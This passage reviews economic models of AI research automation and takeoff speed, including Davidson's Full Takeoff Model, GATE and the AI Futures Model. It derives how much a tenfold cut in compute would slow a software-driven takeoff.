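The weakest part of this is the Pareto tail. Tadepalli fitted it to the times human professionals took to complete METR tasks, but only 15 of these tasks took longer than four hours, and the longest took 18.5 hours. Taken literally, the fit implies that AI with a 32-hour time horizon could do about 95% of all research work. Research projects often take months, and tasks this short can't be used to estimate how much of the work those projects make up. METR's tasks are also tidier than real research, with a clear scope and automatic scoring.

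A task's length is also an imperfect measure of its difficulty. According to Chan and colleagues, GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete in hours or days. A short but difficult task could hold up research long after AI has learned to do longer ones.

Capability returns could nevertheless be considerably lower than estimated and still meet the condition. Fitting the tail to all tasks longer than one hour lowers k to 0.52, which would reduce the returns to about 1.4. Setting σ to zero, so that no task can replace another, would reduce them to about 1.3. Making both changes would reduce them to about 0.5, and the condition would fail.

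Chan and colleagues extrapolate METR's data more simply. Time horizons have doubled about every three months since 2024, so they tentatively expect that by mid-2028 AI will be able to complete research projects lasting several months. This method doesn't require a guess about the distribution of tasks, but a modeller can't use it to estimate how much of the research people would still have to do.

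### Both conditions hold in about half of the simulations

To see how much the uncertainty matters, Tadepalli ran the calculation 200,000 times with inputs drawn at random from ranges that span the published evidence. Both conditions held in 49% of the runs. Only the capability condition held in 37%, only the efficiency condition in 7%, and neither in 7%.

The 49% is the share of draws from ranges Tadepalli chose, and he warns against reading it as the probability of an explosion. He thinks the data are too noisy to support a precise probability even if the model is right. The 95% interval runs from 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency returns and from 0.60 to 8.22 for capability returns. The median for capability returns is 2.01 instead of 3.45 because the ranges for k and σ extend much further below his main values than above them.

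He is more confident in his finding that efficiency returns were the lower of the two in 80% of the draws. A government that wanted to slow AI progress could therefore concentrate on efficiency. With his main values, lowering efficiency returns by about 6% would rule out an explosion. But if those returns were really 2.52, the government would have to lower them by 60%, so the 6% figure isn't much use as a target.

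An explosion with efficiency returns of 1.07 would also accelerate extremely slowly in the long run. For progress to become ten times as fast, AI would have to become at least 10¹⁵ times as efficient, well beyond the 11 orders of magnitude that Davidson and Houlden chose as their median distance to the limits of software. Most of the acceleration would have to come earlier, while AI was taking over new tasks and the company still had AI labour to spare.

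### What the task model leaves out

The model leaves out experiment compute, which Tadepalli calls one of the biggest potential bottlenecks. If Whitfill and Wu's near-zero estimate of substitution between labour and large experiments is right, progress could stall even if both of his conditions are met. The model also leaves out training compute and the company's choice of how to divide its chips between training, experiments and AI researchers. It can therefore show how a cut in compute reduces AI labour, but not how much the cut slows progress overall.

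The model also treats quality and quantity as interchangeable within each task. AI that chooses research directions better than any human counts only as more efficient at that task, as if it had made the same choices with fewer resources. This brings back part of the Radford problem, since a great researcher's advantage may lie in doing a few tasks exceptionally well. Tadepalli finds the assumption easier to accept for a single task than for research as a whole, but acknowledges that it excludes an explosion driven by superhuman research judgement. He also considers the model unsuitable for studying full automation.

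### Measuring the feedback loop directly

Tom Cunningham and eight other economists avoid many of these assumptions in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (September 2026). They think nobody understands the differences between human and AI researchers well enough to model how their work combines. They would instead measure how much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable, whatever the reason. Cunningham and his co-author Parker Whitfill write in a 2026 note for METR that they want to know whether to expect the past five years' rapid growth in AI capabilities to accelerate.

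In their rough check of whether the loop already sustains itself, the threshold of 15% more research effort per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index comes from two estimates:

- They set r to one, because they put the growth of both software efficiency and research inputs at threefold a year.
- Comparing AI models' training compute with their scores suggests that multiplying effective compute by 2.7, or one log point, adds about 6.5 points.

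An extra point therefore has to raise research effort by 1/6.5, or about 15%. The third number in the condition is the actual increase, which is the hardest to measure.

The figure of about 9% comes from comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Early 2025 studies found no clear benefit from AI, while engineers at Anthropic have reported that it makes them about four times as productive. Spread over the 16 points, that fourfold gain is about 9% per point. The product of the three numbers is then about 0.56, so the loop is a little over half as strong as it would have to be.

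The real figure could well be lower. Even if engineers are four times as productive, research effort hasn't quadrupled, because it also depends on compute. If labour has a weight of one third in a Cobb-Douglas function, as its share of spending suggests, research effort has risen only 1.6-fold, or about 3% per point.

Other assumptions would make the loop stronger. Epoch AI's best guess of tenfold software progress a year would raise r to 2.1 and lower the threshold to about 7% per point, so a gain of 9% would be enough. The average also doesn't show whether the gain per point has risen recently. If one of the two doublings in the fourfold gain came in the last four points, each of those points added about 19%. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is growing and don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

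They also suggest estimating the third number from a company's spending. An older study of the trade-off between training and inference implies that one extra point is worth 15% to 30% more AI researchers. Multiplying this by the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers gives the effect on total research effort. At 30%, a company would have to spend about half of its research budget on AI researchers to reach the 15% threshold, and at 15% even the whole budget would fall just short. No company publishes this share, but OpenAI has reported that the share of its research compute used for internal coding grew a hundredfold in the six months to July 2026.

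Like Tadepalli, Cunningham and colleagues expect partial automation to create bottlenecks, but they also consider bottlenecks within the software. Suppose two processes each use half of a company's training compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI makes that process a thousand times as efficient, the company still needs about half as much compute as before, so overall efficiency only about doubles. This spurt of progress ends unless AI learns to improve the other process too.

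A METR experiment suggests that extra AI labour already runs into limits of this kind. AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. They found improvements cheaply at first, but made little further progress after spending a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors kept finding improvements, at an estimated $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed. The figures for AI come from a single run on one problem. If they are typical, AI's capability currently limits research more than its efficiency does, and making AI cheaper to run would help research little until AI can find the harder improvements. Tadepalli's result that efficiency is the likely bottleneck could still hold later, once AI can do most of the tasks and the company no longer has AI labour to spare.

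## How the full takeoff models are assembled

A full takeoff model joins the equations for research effort, software progress and automation into a loop, and a computer runs the loop in short steps of simulated time. At each step, the program:

1. multiplies training compute by software efficiency to get effective compute
2. works out how much research AI can do at that level of effective compute
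3. combines the work of AI and people with experiment compute to get research effort
4. uses the law of motion to calculate how much software improves during the step
5. adds the new chips and starts again.

Each milestone corresponds to a level of effective compute or automation, so the program can record the date when the simulation passes it. Takeoff time is the time between two of these dates. Like Davidson and Houlden, the modellers repeat the simulation many times with random inputs.

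Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, GATE and the AI Futures Model all use this loop but fill it in differently.

| | Full Takeoff Model (2023) | GATE (2025) | AI Futures Model (December 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability target | Training compute for human-level AI, estimated from the brain | The same approach | Trend in the length of coding tasks AI can complete |
| How automation raises research effort | AI takes over research tasks | AI takes over tasks across the economy | AI takes over coding, then improves at choosing experiments |
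| How effort becomes software efficiency | Jones's equation | Jones's equation | Jones's equation |
| How compute grows | Assumed investment trends, which AI speeds up | Investment calculated within a model of the economy | A projection fixed in advance |

### Davidson's Full Takeoff Model

In a 2023 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Davidson started from Cotra's brain-based estimates of the compute needed to train human-level AI. His median was 10³⁶ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. He then estimated how much less compute it would take to train AI that could do only 20% of the cognitive tasks in the economy.

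The evidence for this second number was thin. Training GPT-3 had taken about 300 times as much compute as training GPT-2, and Davidson guessed that two more jumps of that size might take AI from 20% of tasks to all of them, a gap of about five orders of magnitude in training compute. In people, a brain 10% larger is associated with about five extra IQ points. Davidson extrapolated this to a brain ten times as large, which would add 120 points, and that suggests a gap of about two orders of magnitude. He called this extrapolation heroic. He settled on four orders of magnitude, so AI that could do 20% of tasks would need 10³² FLOP, but he considered anything from one to eight plausible.

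The gains from partial automation are limited in the same way as in Tadepalli's model, but with an elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) of two thirds instead of 0.61. If people still do a share H of the research tasks, output rises by a factor of between 1/H and 1/H³, so automating half of the tasks multiplies output by two to eight. Experiment compute is a separate input that AI labour can't fully replace.

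Davidson then used Jones's equation, with software efficiency doubling 1.25 times for each doubling of cumulative research spending. He deliberately chose a cautious rate of software progress, a doubling every two and a half years (about 1.3-fold a year), which is well below more recent estimates.

Compute grows slowly in the model until investors "wake up", which Davidson assumed would happen when AI could automate 6% of the economy's tasks. The share of the world's AI chips in the largest training run then triples every year until it reaches a limit, and total spending on chips doubles every three years. AI also speeds up hardware research and economic growth, both of which add compute.

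Davidson's estimate of takeoff time, from 20% to 100% of the economy's cognitive tasks, changed a lot as he added detail.

| Calculation | Takeoff time |
|---|---|
| Four orders of magnitude divided by an average speed of half an order a year | 8 years |
| Full model without AI automation | 12 years |
| Full model with AI automation and best-guess inputs | 5 years |
| Median of simulations with random inputs | 3 years |

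AI automation shortened takeoff by a factor of about two and a half. The median simulation was faster than the best-guess run partly because the inputs limit each other. For example, if human-level AI needs only a thousand times the effective compute of today's largest training run, the gap between AI that can do 20% of tasks and AI that can do all of them must be less than a thousandfold. In some simulations, AI research was also easier to automate than other work, so AI was already speeding up research when takeoff began. Takeoff finished within 0.8 years in a tenth of the simulations and took more than 12.5 years in another tenth.

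In 2023, Davidson's median year for AI that could do all cognitive tasks was 2043, ten years earlier than with Cotra's method. Compute and algorithms have since improved faster than he expected, and AI Futures Project reported in December 2025 that the updated model gave medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson also guessed that getting from human-level AI to superintelligence would probably take less than a year, unless people chose to go slower. His main reason was that human-level AI would increase software research effort more than tenfold at a time when software efficiency was already doubling about once a year. If progress became ten times as fast, efficiency would double ten times in a year, a thousandfold improvement ignoring diminishing returns. But the model's main purpose was to describe the approach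 to human-level AI, which he considered the more likely source of a fast takeoff.

### GATE

Like Davidson's model, GATE uses a brain-based target and automates work task by task. But GATE is an integrated assessment model, a type best known from climate economics, where it links a model of the climate to one of the economy. In GATE, investment pays for the compute to train and run AI, more capable AI automates more work, and the richer economy can invest more. Davidson assumed how quickly investment would grow after the wake-up, while GATE calculates what share of output the economy would invest.

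Epoch AI's *Announcing GATE* presents an interactive version of the GATE model that lets users enter their own assumptions. Epoch recommends the model for finding general patterns and warns that its numerical predictions are much less reliable. For some inputs, the program fails to find the best path of investment and returns a wrong answer. Epoch advises anyone who gets a strange result to change an input slightly and see whether the result jumps.

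At the end of 2025, GATE gave 2034 as the year of human-level AI when run with its median inputs. Both GATE and the Full Takeoff Model can simulate the period after full automation, but neither Davidson nor Epoch claims that the models describe this period well.

Both models are also awkward for estimating how much a compute cut would slow takeoff. In each, compute depends partly on AI progress, so a modeller who removes chips also has to decide whether the economy would replace them.

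### Automating the coders

The AI Futures Model takes the company's compute as an input, so a modeller can simply lower it. Its other advantage for this question is that its makers built it to continue all the way to superintelligence. Its first milestone is the Automated Coder, and the modellers get the effective compute for it from METR's time horizons:

1. They extend the trend in time horizons until it reaches the length of task that an Automated Coder would have to manage.
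2. They estimate how effective compute would have grown along the way if AI hadn't helped with research. This gives the effective compute for the milestone.
3. They draw an S-shaped curve for the share of coding tasks AI can do at each level of effective compute. It passes through 100% at the Automated Coder and has to match their estimate of how much AI helps coders today.

Lifland estimated that the time horizon needed was about 130 years of human work. Another modeller thought this was far too long and chose a lower number. The disagreement matters less than it seems because the modellers expect each doubling of the time horizon to be easier than the last, so the trend reaches any horizon within a finite time. But the dates are very sensitive to how much easier the doublings get. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a research note by Thomas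 Kwa, reports that changing this input could move the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

Coding tasks in this model have a σ of one third, which makes them stronger complements than research tasks are in Davidson's. If AI can do half of the coding tasks and supplies unlimited labour for them, total coding labour rises only 2.8-fold, compared with eightfold in Davidson's formula. The model then takes the square root of coding labour to allow for duplicated work, so a 2.8-fold increase counts as only a 1.7-fold increase.

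### Experiment throughput

Coders turn research ideas into experiments, and the experiments run on chips. The model combines coding labour (L) and experiment compute (K) into experiment throughput (X), the rate at which the company gets experiments done:

X = [α × (K^0.65)^ρ + (1 − α) × (L^0.5)^ρ]^(1/ρ)

This is the CES function again, but with separate exponents on coding labour and experiment compute to account for duplicated work. Doubling coding labour counts as 1.4 times as much labour, and doubling experiment compute counts as 1.6 times as much compute. The median value of ρ is about −0.155, which is within Davidson's estimated range of −0.2 to 0. It implies a σ of about 0.87, so the inputs are weak complements.

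The percentage rise in throughput from one per cent more experiment compute is

ε = 0.65 × α × K^(0.65ρ) / [α × K^(0.65ρ) + (1 − α) × L^(0.5ρ)]

As coding labour grows, compute's share of the sum rises towards one, as in the ordinary CES function with complements. With unlimited coding labour, the elasticity of throughput with respect to compute is therefore 0.65. Throughput is then α^(1/ρ) × K^0.65, so a tenfold cut in experiment compute reduces throughput to 22% of its original level.

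How close the elasticity gets to 0.65 depends on how much the company could gain from extra coding labour. Lifland's 90% interval for the speed-up from unlimited coding labour is 2 to 201. The table uses a maximum speed-up of 20, which is close to the geometric mean of those two bounds, and keeps ρ at −0.155 and experiment compute fixed.

| Coding labour relative to today | Pace of software progress relative to today | Compute elasticity |
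|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.41 |
| 100 | 2.1 | 0.46 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 0.50 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.1 | 0.54 |
| Unlimited | 20 | 0.65 |

The elasticity stays well below 0.65 even with a million times as much coding labour. Today it would be 0.58 if unlimited coding labour could only double the pace of progress, and 0.29 if it could make progress 201 times as fast. So 0.65 is an upper limit, and a good approximation only if the company is already very short of experiment compute.

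Kwa asked Lifland why the model doesn't use a Cobb-Douglas function, since the plausible range for ρ includes zero. Lifland answered that progress would then become infinitely fast if a company had unlimited compute and a fixed staff. Kwa found this less implausible than Lifland did, and expected the choice to have little effect on the model's dates because the ratio of labour to compute changes only 10- to 100-fold before AI automates nearly all research.

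### Research taste

A company with perfect coders still has to decide which experiments to run. The modellers call the skill of doing this well research taste, and it includes setting research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. Research effort is taste multiplied by experiment throughput, so if a company's researchers choose experiments that are twice as valuable, it makes progress twice as fast with the same chips.

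The model measures research taste on a human scale. A researcher at the 99.9th percentile, about 3.1 standard deviations above the median, gets 3.7 times as much value from each experiment as the median researcher, so each standard deviation multiplies the value by about 1.5. Each time effective compute doubles, AI moves up this scale by the same number of standard deviations. AI replaces the researchers whose taste it surpasses. At first these are only the researchers with the worst taste, so the company's average taste improves slowly. The improvement speeds up once AI has better taste than most of the staff.

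In a survey of 12 people, the modellers found roughly the same gain per standard deviation near the top of the human range as in the middle. This weakly supports the scale within the human range but provides no support beyond it. If the scale held that far, someone nine standard deviations above the median would choose experiments about 45 times as valuable as the median researcher's. The model includes an upper limit on taste, so the gains eventually shrink.

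One reader objected that taste isn't a general ability that improves with effective compute. The reader argued that researchers learn which experiments are worth running by doing experiments, and that this knowledge goes out of date as the field moves on. If this is right, a company with less experiment compute would also develop taste more slowly, and the model understates how much the company depends on compute.

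### Acceleration from taste alone

Better taste could set off a software intelligence explosion without any more coding labour or chips. To see when, suppose that AI does all the research and that experiment throughput is constant. Research effort then depends only on taste. Let m be the number of times taste doubles when effective compute doubles once. With compute fixed, effective compute rises in proportion to software efficiency, so taste is proportional to S^m and the law of motion becomes

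growth rate of S = constant × S^(m−β)

This equation has the same form as the earlier one for full automation, with m in place of λ, so progress accelerates if m is greater than β. The exponent λ doesn't appear because the formula for throughput already accounts for duplicated work. The modellers call this kind of acceleration a taste-only singularity.

The speed of the takeoff can be measured by how long each doubling of research taste takes. Taste doubles after 1/m doublings of software efficiency, and over that period the pace of progress changes by a factor of 2^(1−β/m). Each doubling of taste therefore takes 2^(β/m−1) times as long as the one before. In the median case, m is 0.248 and β is 0.315, so each doubling takes about 20% longer than the last and taste alone doesn't produce an explosion.

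The range around this median is wide. In 38% of the simulations the doublings get faster, and in 17% each doubling takes less than 0.7 times as long as the one before. Even without a taste-only singularity, the company still reaches superintelligence quickly in many simulations, because compute keeps growing and coding keeps improving.

The least certain part of this calculation is m. At its median value, AI would need about 200 times as much effective compute to get from the taste of a median researcher to that of a researcher at the 99.9th percentile. The modellers estimated m from how quickly AI had moved through the human range on other measures. Experiments on research taste itself would be better evidence.

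### Later milestones

AI reaches the Superhuman AI Researcher milestone when its research taste matches that of the best human researcher. The next milestone before ASI is the Superintelligent AI Researcher. Its lead over the company's best researcher is twice that researcher's lead over the median one.

The model also includes an AI that is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The modellers define it as an AI that could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, given the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare. Their conversion from research ability to general ability is very rough, so the dates for general milestones such as ASI are less reliable than those for research milestones.

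### How compute enters the model

The modellers project the company's compute in advance and divide it between training, experiments and automated coders in fixed shares. Kwa asked why the company doesn't choose the best division at each moment. One of the modellers replied that it isn't clear what "best" would mean. For example, if the company wanted the most capable model at the end of the year, it should spend all its compute on experiments first and then all of it on training, which would be a strange way to run a company.

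The projected growth of compute slows over time, so takeoff takes longer if it starts later. When Kwa changed the input for how much easier each doubling of the time horizon gets, the time from Automated Coder to ASI rose from 2.7 years to more than four. To find out why, one of the modellers delayed the Automated Coder to about the start of 2040 in two different ways. Takeoff lasted four years and two months both times. This suggests that the inputs for time horizons affect the length of takeoff mainly by changing when it starts, and therefore how fast compute is growing at that point.

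### The forecasts of December 2025

With Lifland's inputs, the model's median date for the Automated Coder was late 2030. He made his forecast later than the model's, mid-2032, to allow for mistakes in the model and a possible shortage of training data. Daniel Kokotajlo, another modeller, got 2029 with his inputs and forecast 2030.

For takeoff, they both adjusted in the other direction, towards a shorter one. With Lifland's inputs, the model's median time from Automated Coder to ASI was about five years, but his own median was two years and Kokotajlo's was one and a half. Apart from the automation of chip production and the wider economy, Lifland's main reason was that a company with vast amounts of AI labour could switch to research that needs less compute, which the model can't represent. Davidson made the same argument against a compute bottleneck. If it is right, the model also overstates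 how much a cut in compute would slow progress.

These adjustments are large compared with the model's own results. Kokotajlo considers it the best available model of AI research automation, but he trusts it less to predict how long takeoff will last than when takeoff will start.

### Why the forecasts moved later than AI 2027's

The same group had built simpler models for its AI 2027 scenario in April 2025. The scenario's dates didn't come directly from these models. Lifland said in the August podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026) that the scenario's overall timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing.

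The group compared its old and new models using the Superhuman Coder, a more demanding milestone than the Automated Coder. A Superhuman Coder is an AI as productive as a company would be if it had 30 copies of each of its coders, all as good as its best one and working 30 times as fast. With median inputs and time horizons that grow faster than exponentially, one of the old models gave an arrival date of January 2027. The new model gives December 2031, nearly five years later.

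| Change to the model | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| Smaller speed-up from AI before the Superhuman Coder | 2 years |
| New estimates of inputs, mostly for time horizons | 1 year |
| Slower growth of the company's compute and staff | 1 year |
| Experiment compute as an input to research | 1 year |

Part of the first delay comes from diminishing returns, which the old model left out by mistake. It assumed that if AI permanently doubled research effort, software would keep improving twice as fast. In Jones's equation, the pace doubles at first, but the company then reaches the harder improvements sooner and the pace falls back towards its old rate. With β at 0.315, software efficiency would never be more than about nine times what it would have been without the doubling. In the old model, software that had been improving tenfold a year would be a thousandfold ahead after three years.

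The rest of that delay comes from a lower estimate of how much AI speeds up research before the Superhuman Coder arrives. The old model overestimated this effect for AI that was halfway there, and a bug caused about half of the difference. With Lifland's median inputs, AI was making software research only about 1.1 times as fast at the end of 2025.

Adding experiment compute caused a delay because the old model treated labour as the only input to software progress. If the speed of progress scales with the square root of labour and nothing else limits research, a hundred times as much coding labour makes progress ten times as fast. In the earlier table, where experiment compute is fixed, the same increase in labour makes progress only about twice as fast. The modellers had therefore credited AI coders with gains that the company couldn't have achieved without more chips.

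Takeoff is also slower in the new model, mainly because of a lower estimate of how quickly AI's taste improves. In the old model, each doubling of the speed-up from AI research took about 0.7 times as long as the one before, compared with 1.2 times for taste alone in the new one. If the first doubling takes three months, five doublings take about 8 months at the old ratio and 22 at the new one.

The old takeoff model held compute fixed. In the new one, compute grows, which can sustain progress when research taste alone would not. The new model therefore has fewer very slow takeoffs, and it also has fewer very fast ones. It still gives a 38% chance of getting from Superhuman Coder to ASI at least as quickly as the old model's median. Fast takeoffs are more common in simulations where AI reaches Superhuman Coder early, because some of the same inputs speed up progress both before and after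 that milestone.

### Changes in 2026

On 8 January 2026 the modellers corrected an error in this comparison. The correction made the new model's Superhuman Coder dates slightly later and its takeoff slightly slower. They also produced a version that counts training compute as it is used, to calculate the effect of a tenfold cut. Separately, they simulated a halt in compute growth.

In February 2026 Kwa published a much simpler alternative to the AI Futures Model, with eight parameters instead of 33. It combines labour and compute with a Cobb-Douglas function, ignores time horizons and research taste, and assumes that AI never fully automates research. People must do the rest, so if AI can do 99% of the work, research labour is at most a hundred times what the human staff could provide alone.

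In Kwa's median simulation, AI automates 99% of AI research in 2032. He concludes that the AI Futures Model's forecasts are fairly robust to simplification, and that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress hits a wall or people deliberately slow it down. This supports the dates for automation but not the length of takeoff, because his model leaves out superhuman research taste and so can't describe the period from the Superhuman AI Researcher to ASI. METR presents it only as a model of when automation will happen.

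His dates depend mainly on β and on how quickly better AI turns into more automation. They hardly depend on how much research progress comes from labour rather than compute, because both grow quickly in all of his simulations. But if a company's compute suddenly fell, it would have much more labour than its chips could support. A model with the wrong compute elasticity can therefore still give reliable dates for automation, but not a reliable estimate of how much a compute cut would slow takeoff.

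## Calculating the effect of a sudden cut in compute

In 2026 the AI Futures Model team calculated that takeoff would last about six times as long if a company suddenly lost 90% of its compute (median estimate, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8 times). If the compute elasticity (ε) is 0.4, a tenfold cut in experiments alone slows software progress only 2.5-fold. The estimated effect on takeoff is larger because the company also trains new models more slowly, and because a shortage of experiments slows progress more once AI labour is plentiful.

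### The two simulated companies

The calculation compares two companies that go from the same first milestone to the same last one. The first company stops adding compute and staff when it reaches the first milestone. The second loses nine tenths of its compute at that moment and stays at the reduced level. The slowdown factor (N) is the second company's takeoff time divided by the first's.

Freezing the inputs in both cases separates the effect of the cut from the effect of halting growth. But it also means that a modeller can't multiply an ordinary forecast by N to find how long takeoff would last after the cut. For example, Lifland's median of two years from Automated Coder to ASI assumes that the company keeps buying chips. If compute were frozen, takeoff would last longer than two years even without a cut, and the cut would multiply that longer time by N.

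In this calculation, experiments, AI researchers and final training all lose nine tenths of their compute. The calculation excludes chips that serve customers, so a company that lost nine tenths of all its chips could reduce the effect on research by serving fewer customers. If half of its chips had been serving customers and it moved all the remaining ones to research, research would lose only four fifths of its compute.

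### Why the older formula fails

Davidson's model, GATE and the original AI Futures Model all calculate effective compute as

E = C × S

where C is all the training computation the company has ever done and S is its current software efficiency. A cut reduces how much computation the company can do each year, but this yearly amount doesn't appear in the formula. The modeller has to express the cut through C, and there are two ways to do it.

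Dividing C by ten to model a tenfold cut in compute overestimates the slowdown. It makes effective compute fall tenfold immediately, as if the company had deleted its best model and had to train a replacement with a tenth of the compute. In reality, the company keeps the model and can continue to train it and use it for research.

The other way is to leave C at its current value and let it grow from there at a tenth of its previous rate. This underestimates the slowdown, because it applies each new algorithm to training that the company finished years ago. Suppose a company has effective compute of 10²⁷ FLOP, measured with today's software, and can add only 10²⁶ FLOP of training in the year after the cut. If software efficiency doubles during that year, the formula gives (10²⁷ + 10²⁶) × 2, or 2.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, so effective compute more than doubles even though the company did very little training.

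The second error is large because software matters so much in these models. AI Futures Project reports that software accounts for most of the progress towards human-level AI in the majority of its simulations. If C barely changes, two companies with equal capability also have nearly equal software, so the cut slows takeoff only by slowing research. A tenfold cut would then make takeoff about 10^ε times as long, or 2.5 times if ε is 0.4 and 4.5 times if ε is 0.65.

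### Counting computation when it happens

The modellers replaced the formula with an equation for how effective compute changes:

dE/dt = T × S

Here T is the training computation the company does per year. Each FLOP counts at the efficiency of the company's software when the company uses that FLOP, and later discoveries don't change its value.

In the example, each of the 10²⁶ FLOP of new training is equivalent to between one and two of today's FLOP, depending on when in the year the company does it. Together they add the equivalent of about 1.4 × 10²⁶ of today's FLOP, so effective compute rises by 14% instead of 120%. The company benefits from a better algorithm only when it uses compute to run it, and it now has only a tenth as much compute to use.

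### Progress falls tenfold, then partly recovers

The modellers measure the pace of AI progress by the growth rate of effective compute:

g = T × S / E

The growth rate g is the effective compute the company adds per year, as a proportion of what it already has. When T falls tenfold, S and E are the same as the day before, so g also falls tenfold. If effective compute had been growing by 20% a month, it now grows by 2% a month.

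The equation for g also shows what happens next. The growth rate of a product is the sum of the growth rates of its parts, so

growth rate of g = growth rate of T + growth rate of S − g

After the cut, T is constant and the first term is zero. Whether progress picks up again depends on whether software efficiency is growing faster than effective compute.

Right after the cut, software improves faster than effective compute grows. The cut reduces the growth rate of effective compute tenfold, but having fewer experiments slows software progress by less than that. Each month of training therefore adds a larger fraction to the company's existing effective compute than the month before, so g, the growth rate of effective compute, rises until it matches the growth rate of software. This pattern is logistic growth, which also describes an animal population that grows until it reaches the number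 its habitat can support.

The recovery is only partial because software itself is improving more slowly than before the cut.

### Deriving the slowdown factor

The derivation compares the two companies at moments when their AI is equally capable, even though the second company gets there much later. Reconstructed from the modellers' assumptions, with f for the size of the cut, it has four steps:

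1. The second company has f times less training compute and the same E. If its capability grows N times more slowly, the formula g = T × S / E implies that it must have f/N times as much software efficiency.
2. Its software improves f^ε times more slowly because it has less compute for research. It improves more slowly by a further factor of (f/N)^β because its software is already better, which makes the remaining improvements harder to find.
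3. Once the recovery is over, capability and software grow at the same rate in each company. The slowdown in software progress is therefore also N, which gives N = f^ε × (f/N)^β.
4. Solving for N gives

N = f^((ε + β)/(1 + β))

The third step still works if takeoff is accelerating. Capability then grows somewhat more slowly than software, but by the same proportion in both companies, so N doesn't change.

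The formula doesn't include the strength of the feedback loop. Equally capable AI systems have equally good research taste, so taste speeds up research by the same factor in both companies and cancels out. So does any other benefit that depends only on capability. A modeller can therefore calculate N without knowing whether takeoff will accelerate or fizzle, although the number of years that N multiplies still depends on which happens.

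Extreme values of the difficulty exponent (β) give sensible results. If β is huge, the second company can't find extra software to make up for its missing chips. It has to reach each level of capability by training at a tenth of the speed, so N is ten. If β is close to zero, extra software is no harder to find, so N is the slowdown in research, 10^ε.

The table gives N for a tenfold cut. Its values include the AI Futures Model's median β of 0.315 and maximum ε of 0.65.

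| Compute elasticity (ε) | Slowdown in research alone | N with β = 0.315 | N with β = 0.5 | N with β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| 0.65 | 4.5 | 5.4 | 5.8 | 6.7 |

With ε at 0.65 and β at 0.5, the second company has 1.7 times as much software efficiency as the first had at the same capability. Its progress is 4.5 times slower because it has less compute for research, and another 1.3 times slower because it has to find harder improvements. Together, these effects slow its progress by a factor of 5.8.

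The same values give N for cuts of other sizes. Halving a company's compute would make takeoff 1.7 times as long, and a hundredfold cut would make it 34 times as long.

### Which elasticity applies during takeoff?

Raising ε from 0.4 to 0.65 lengthens takeoff by about half. The lower value is roughly right for experiments today, but the modellers justify a higher one by arguing that research during takeoff is severely short of experiment compute.

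*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) assumes that investment in compute drives algorithmic progress, which rules out a software-only explosion. The tenfold-cut calculation is less restrictive, because it allows better AI to speed up research with the same chips.

However, the shortage of experiments isn't enough to justify a compute elasticity of 0.65. In the earlier example from the AI Futures Model, the elasticity was still only 0.54 after coding labour had grown a millionfold.

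But the cut also removes chips that run AI coders, so once AI does all the coding, it reduces both inputs to experiment throughput. The overall exponent is then a weighted average of 0.65 for experiment compute and 0.5 for coding labour. With a millionfold increase in coding labour, compute has a weight of 83%, so the average is about 0.62. If β is 0.5, this makes N 5.6 instead of 5.8. So 0.65 is a good approximation after coding is automated, even if the company isn't completely bottlenecked by experiments.

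A Cobb-Douglas function gives a similar result. If the parallelisation exponent (λ) is 0.6, the exponent on total compute is also 0.6 once AI does all the research, so N is 5.4 when β is 0.5. The dispute over how well labour can replace compute therefore matters less for a cut in all compute than for a software intelligence explosion.

Before coding is automated, people still do part of the work, and a cut in compute doesn't remove them, so the elasticity and N are both lower. When the modellers simulated a cut two years before the Automated Coder, the median slowdown fell to about five.

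The formula also assumes that the elasticity stays the same, but in the AI Futures Model it rises slightly as compute gets scarcer. With today's balance of labour and compute, a tenfold cut in experiments would reduce research effort 2.7-fold, rather than the 2.6-fold implied by a constant elasticity of 0.41, its starting value. This error is small compared with the uncertainty about the elasticity.

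### Cutting only training or only research

The derivation also works when the three uses of compute don't shrink equally. If training compute falls by a factor a, and compute for experiments and AI researchers falls by a factor b, then

N = a^(β/(1 + β)) × b^(ε/(1 + β))

With ε at 0.65 and β at 0.5, a tenfold cut in training compute alone makes takeoff 2.2 times as long, and a tenfold cut in research compute alone makes it 2.7 times as long. Multiplying the unrounded factors gives the factor of 5.8 for a tenfold cut in both.

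A government that limited only the size of training runs would therefore get well under half of the slowdown, even if the company left the spare chips idle. The company would probably use them for experiments, which would make the limit even less effective.

The formula also gives the best way to divide compute if the company has to choose one division and keep it. The best share for training is β/(β + ε), or 43% in this example. This share doesn't depend on how much compute the company has, so a company that already used the best division before the cut has no reason to change it afterwards. That supports the modellers' assumption that all three uses shrink in proportion.

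### Short takeoffs slow down more

N is the slowdown after progress has recovered from the cut. Until then, progress is even slower, so a takeoff that ends early in the recovery lasts more than N times as long.

Dividing the equation for software progress by the equation for effective compute removes time and gives the software progress the company makes per unit of capability it gains. With the same software and the same capability, this ratio is f^(1−ε) times larger after the cut, because training slows by a factor of f and research by only f^ε. If f is 10 and ε is 0.65, it is 2.2 times larger. The company's software therefore gradually becomes more efficient than the first company's was at the same capability, which produces the recovery.

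Now suppose that better AI speeds up research just enough to offset the rising difficulty, so that without the cut effective compute and software efficiency would both keep growing at a steady rate. Once effective compute has risen x-fold since the cut, its growth is slower than it would have been at the same capability by a factor of

f / [A − (A − 1) × x^(−(1+β))]^(1/(1+β)), where A = f^(1−ε)

At the moment of the cut, x and the bracket both equal one, and the slowdown is the full f. As x grows, the bracket approaches A and the slowdown approaches N. The table uses a tenfold cut, an ε of 0.65, a β of 0.5 and a company whose effective compute would grow tenfold a year without the cut.

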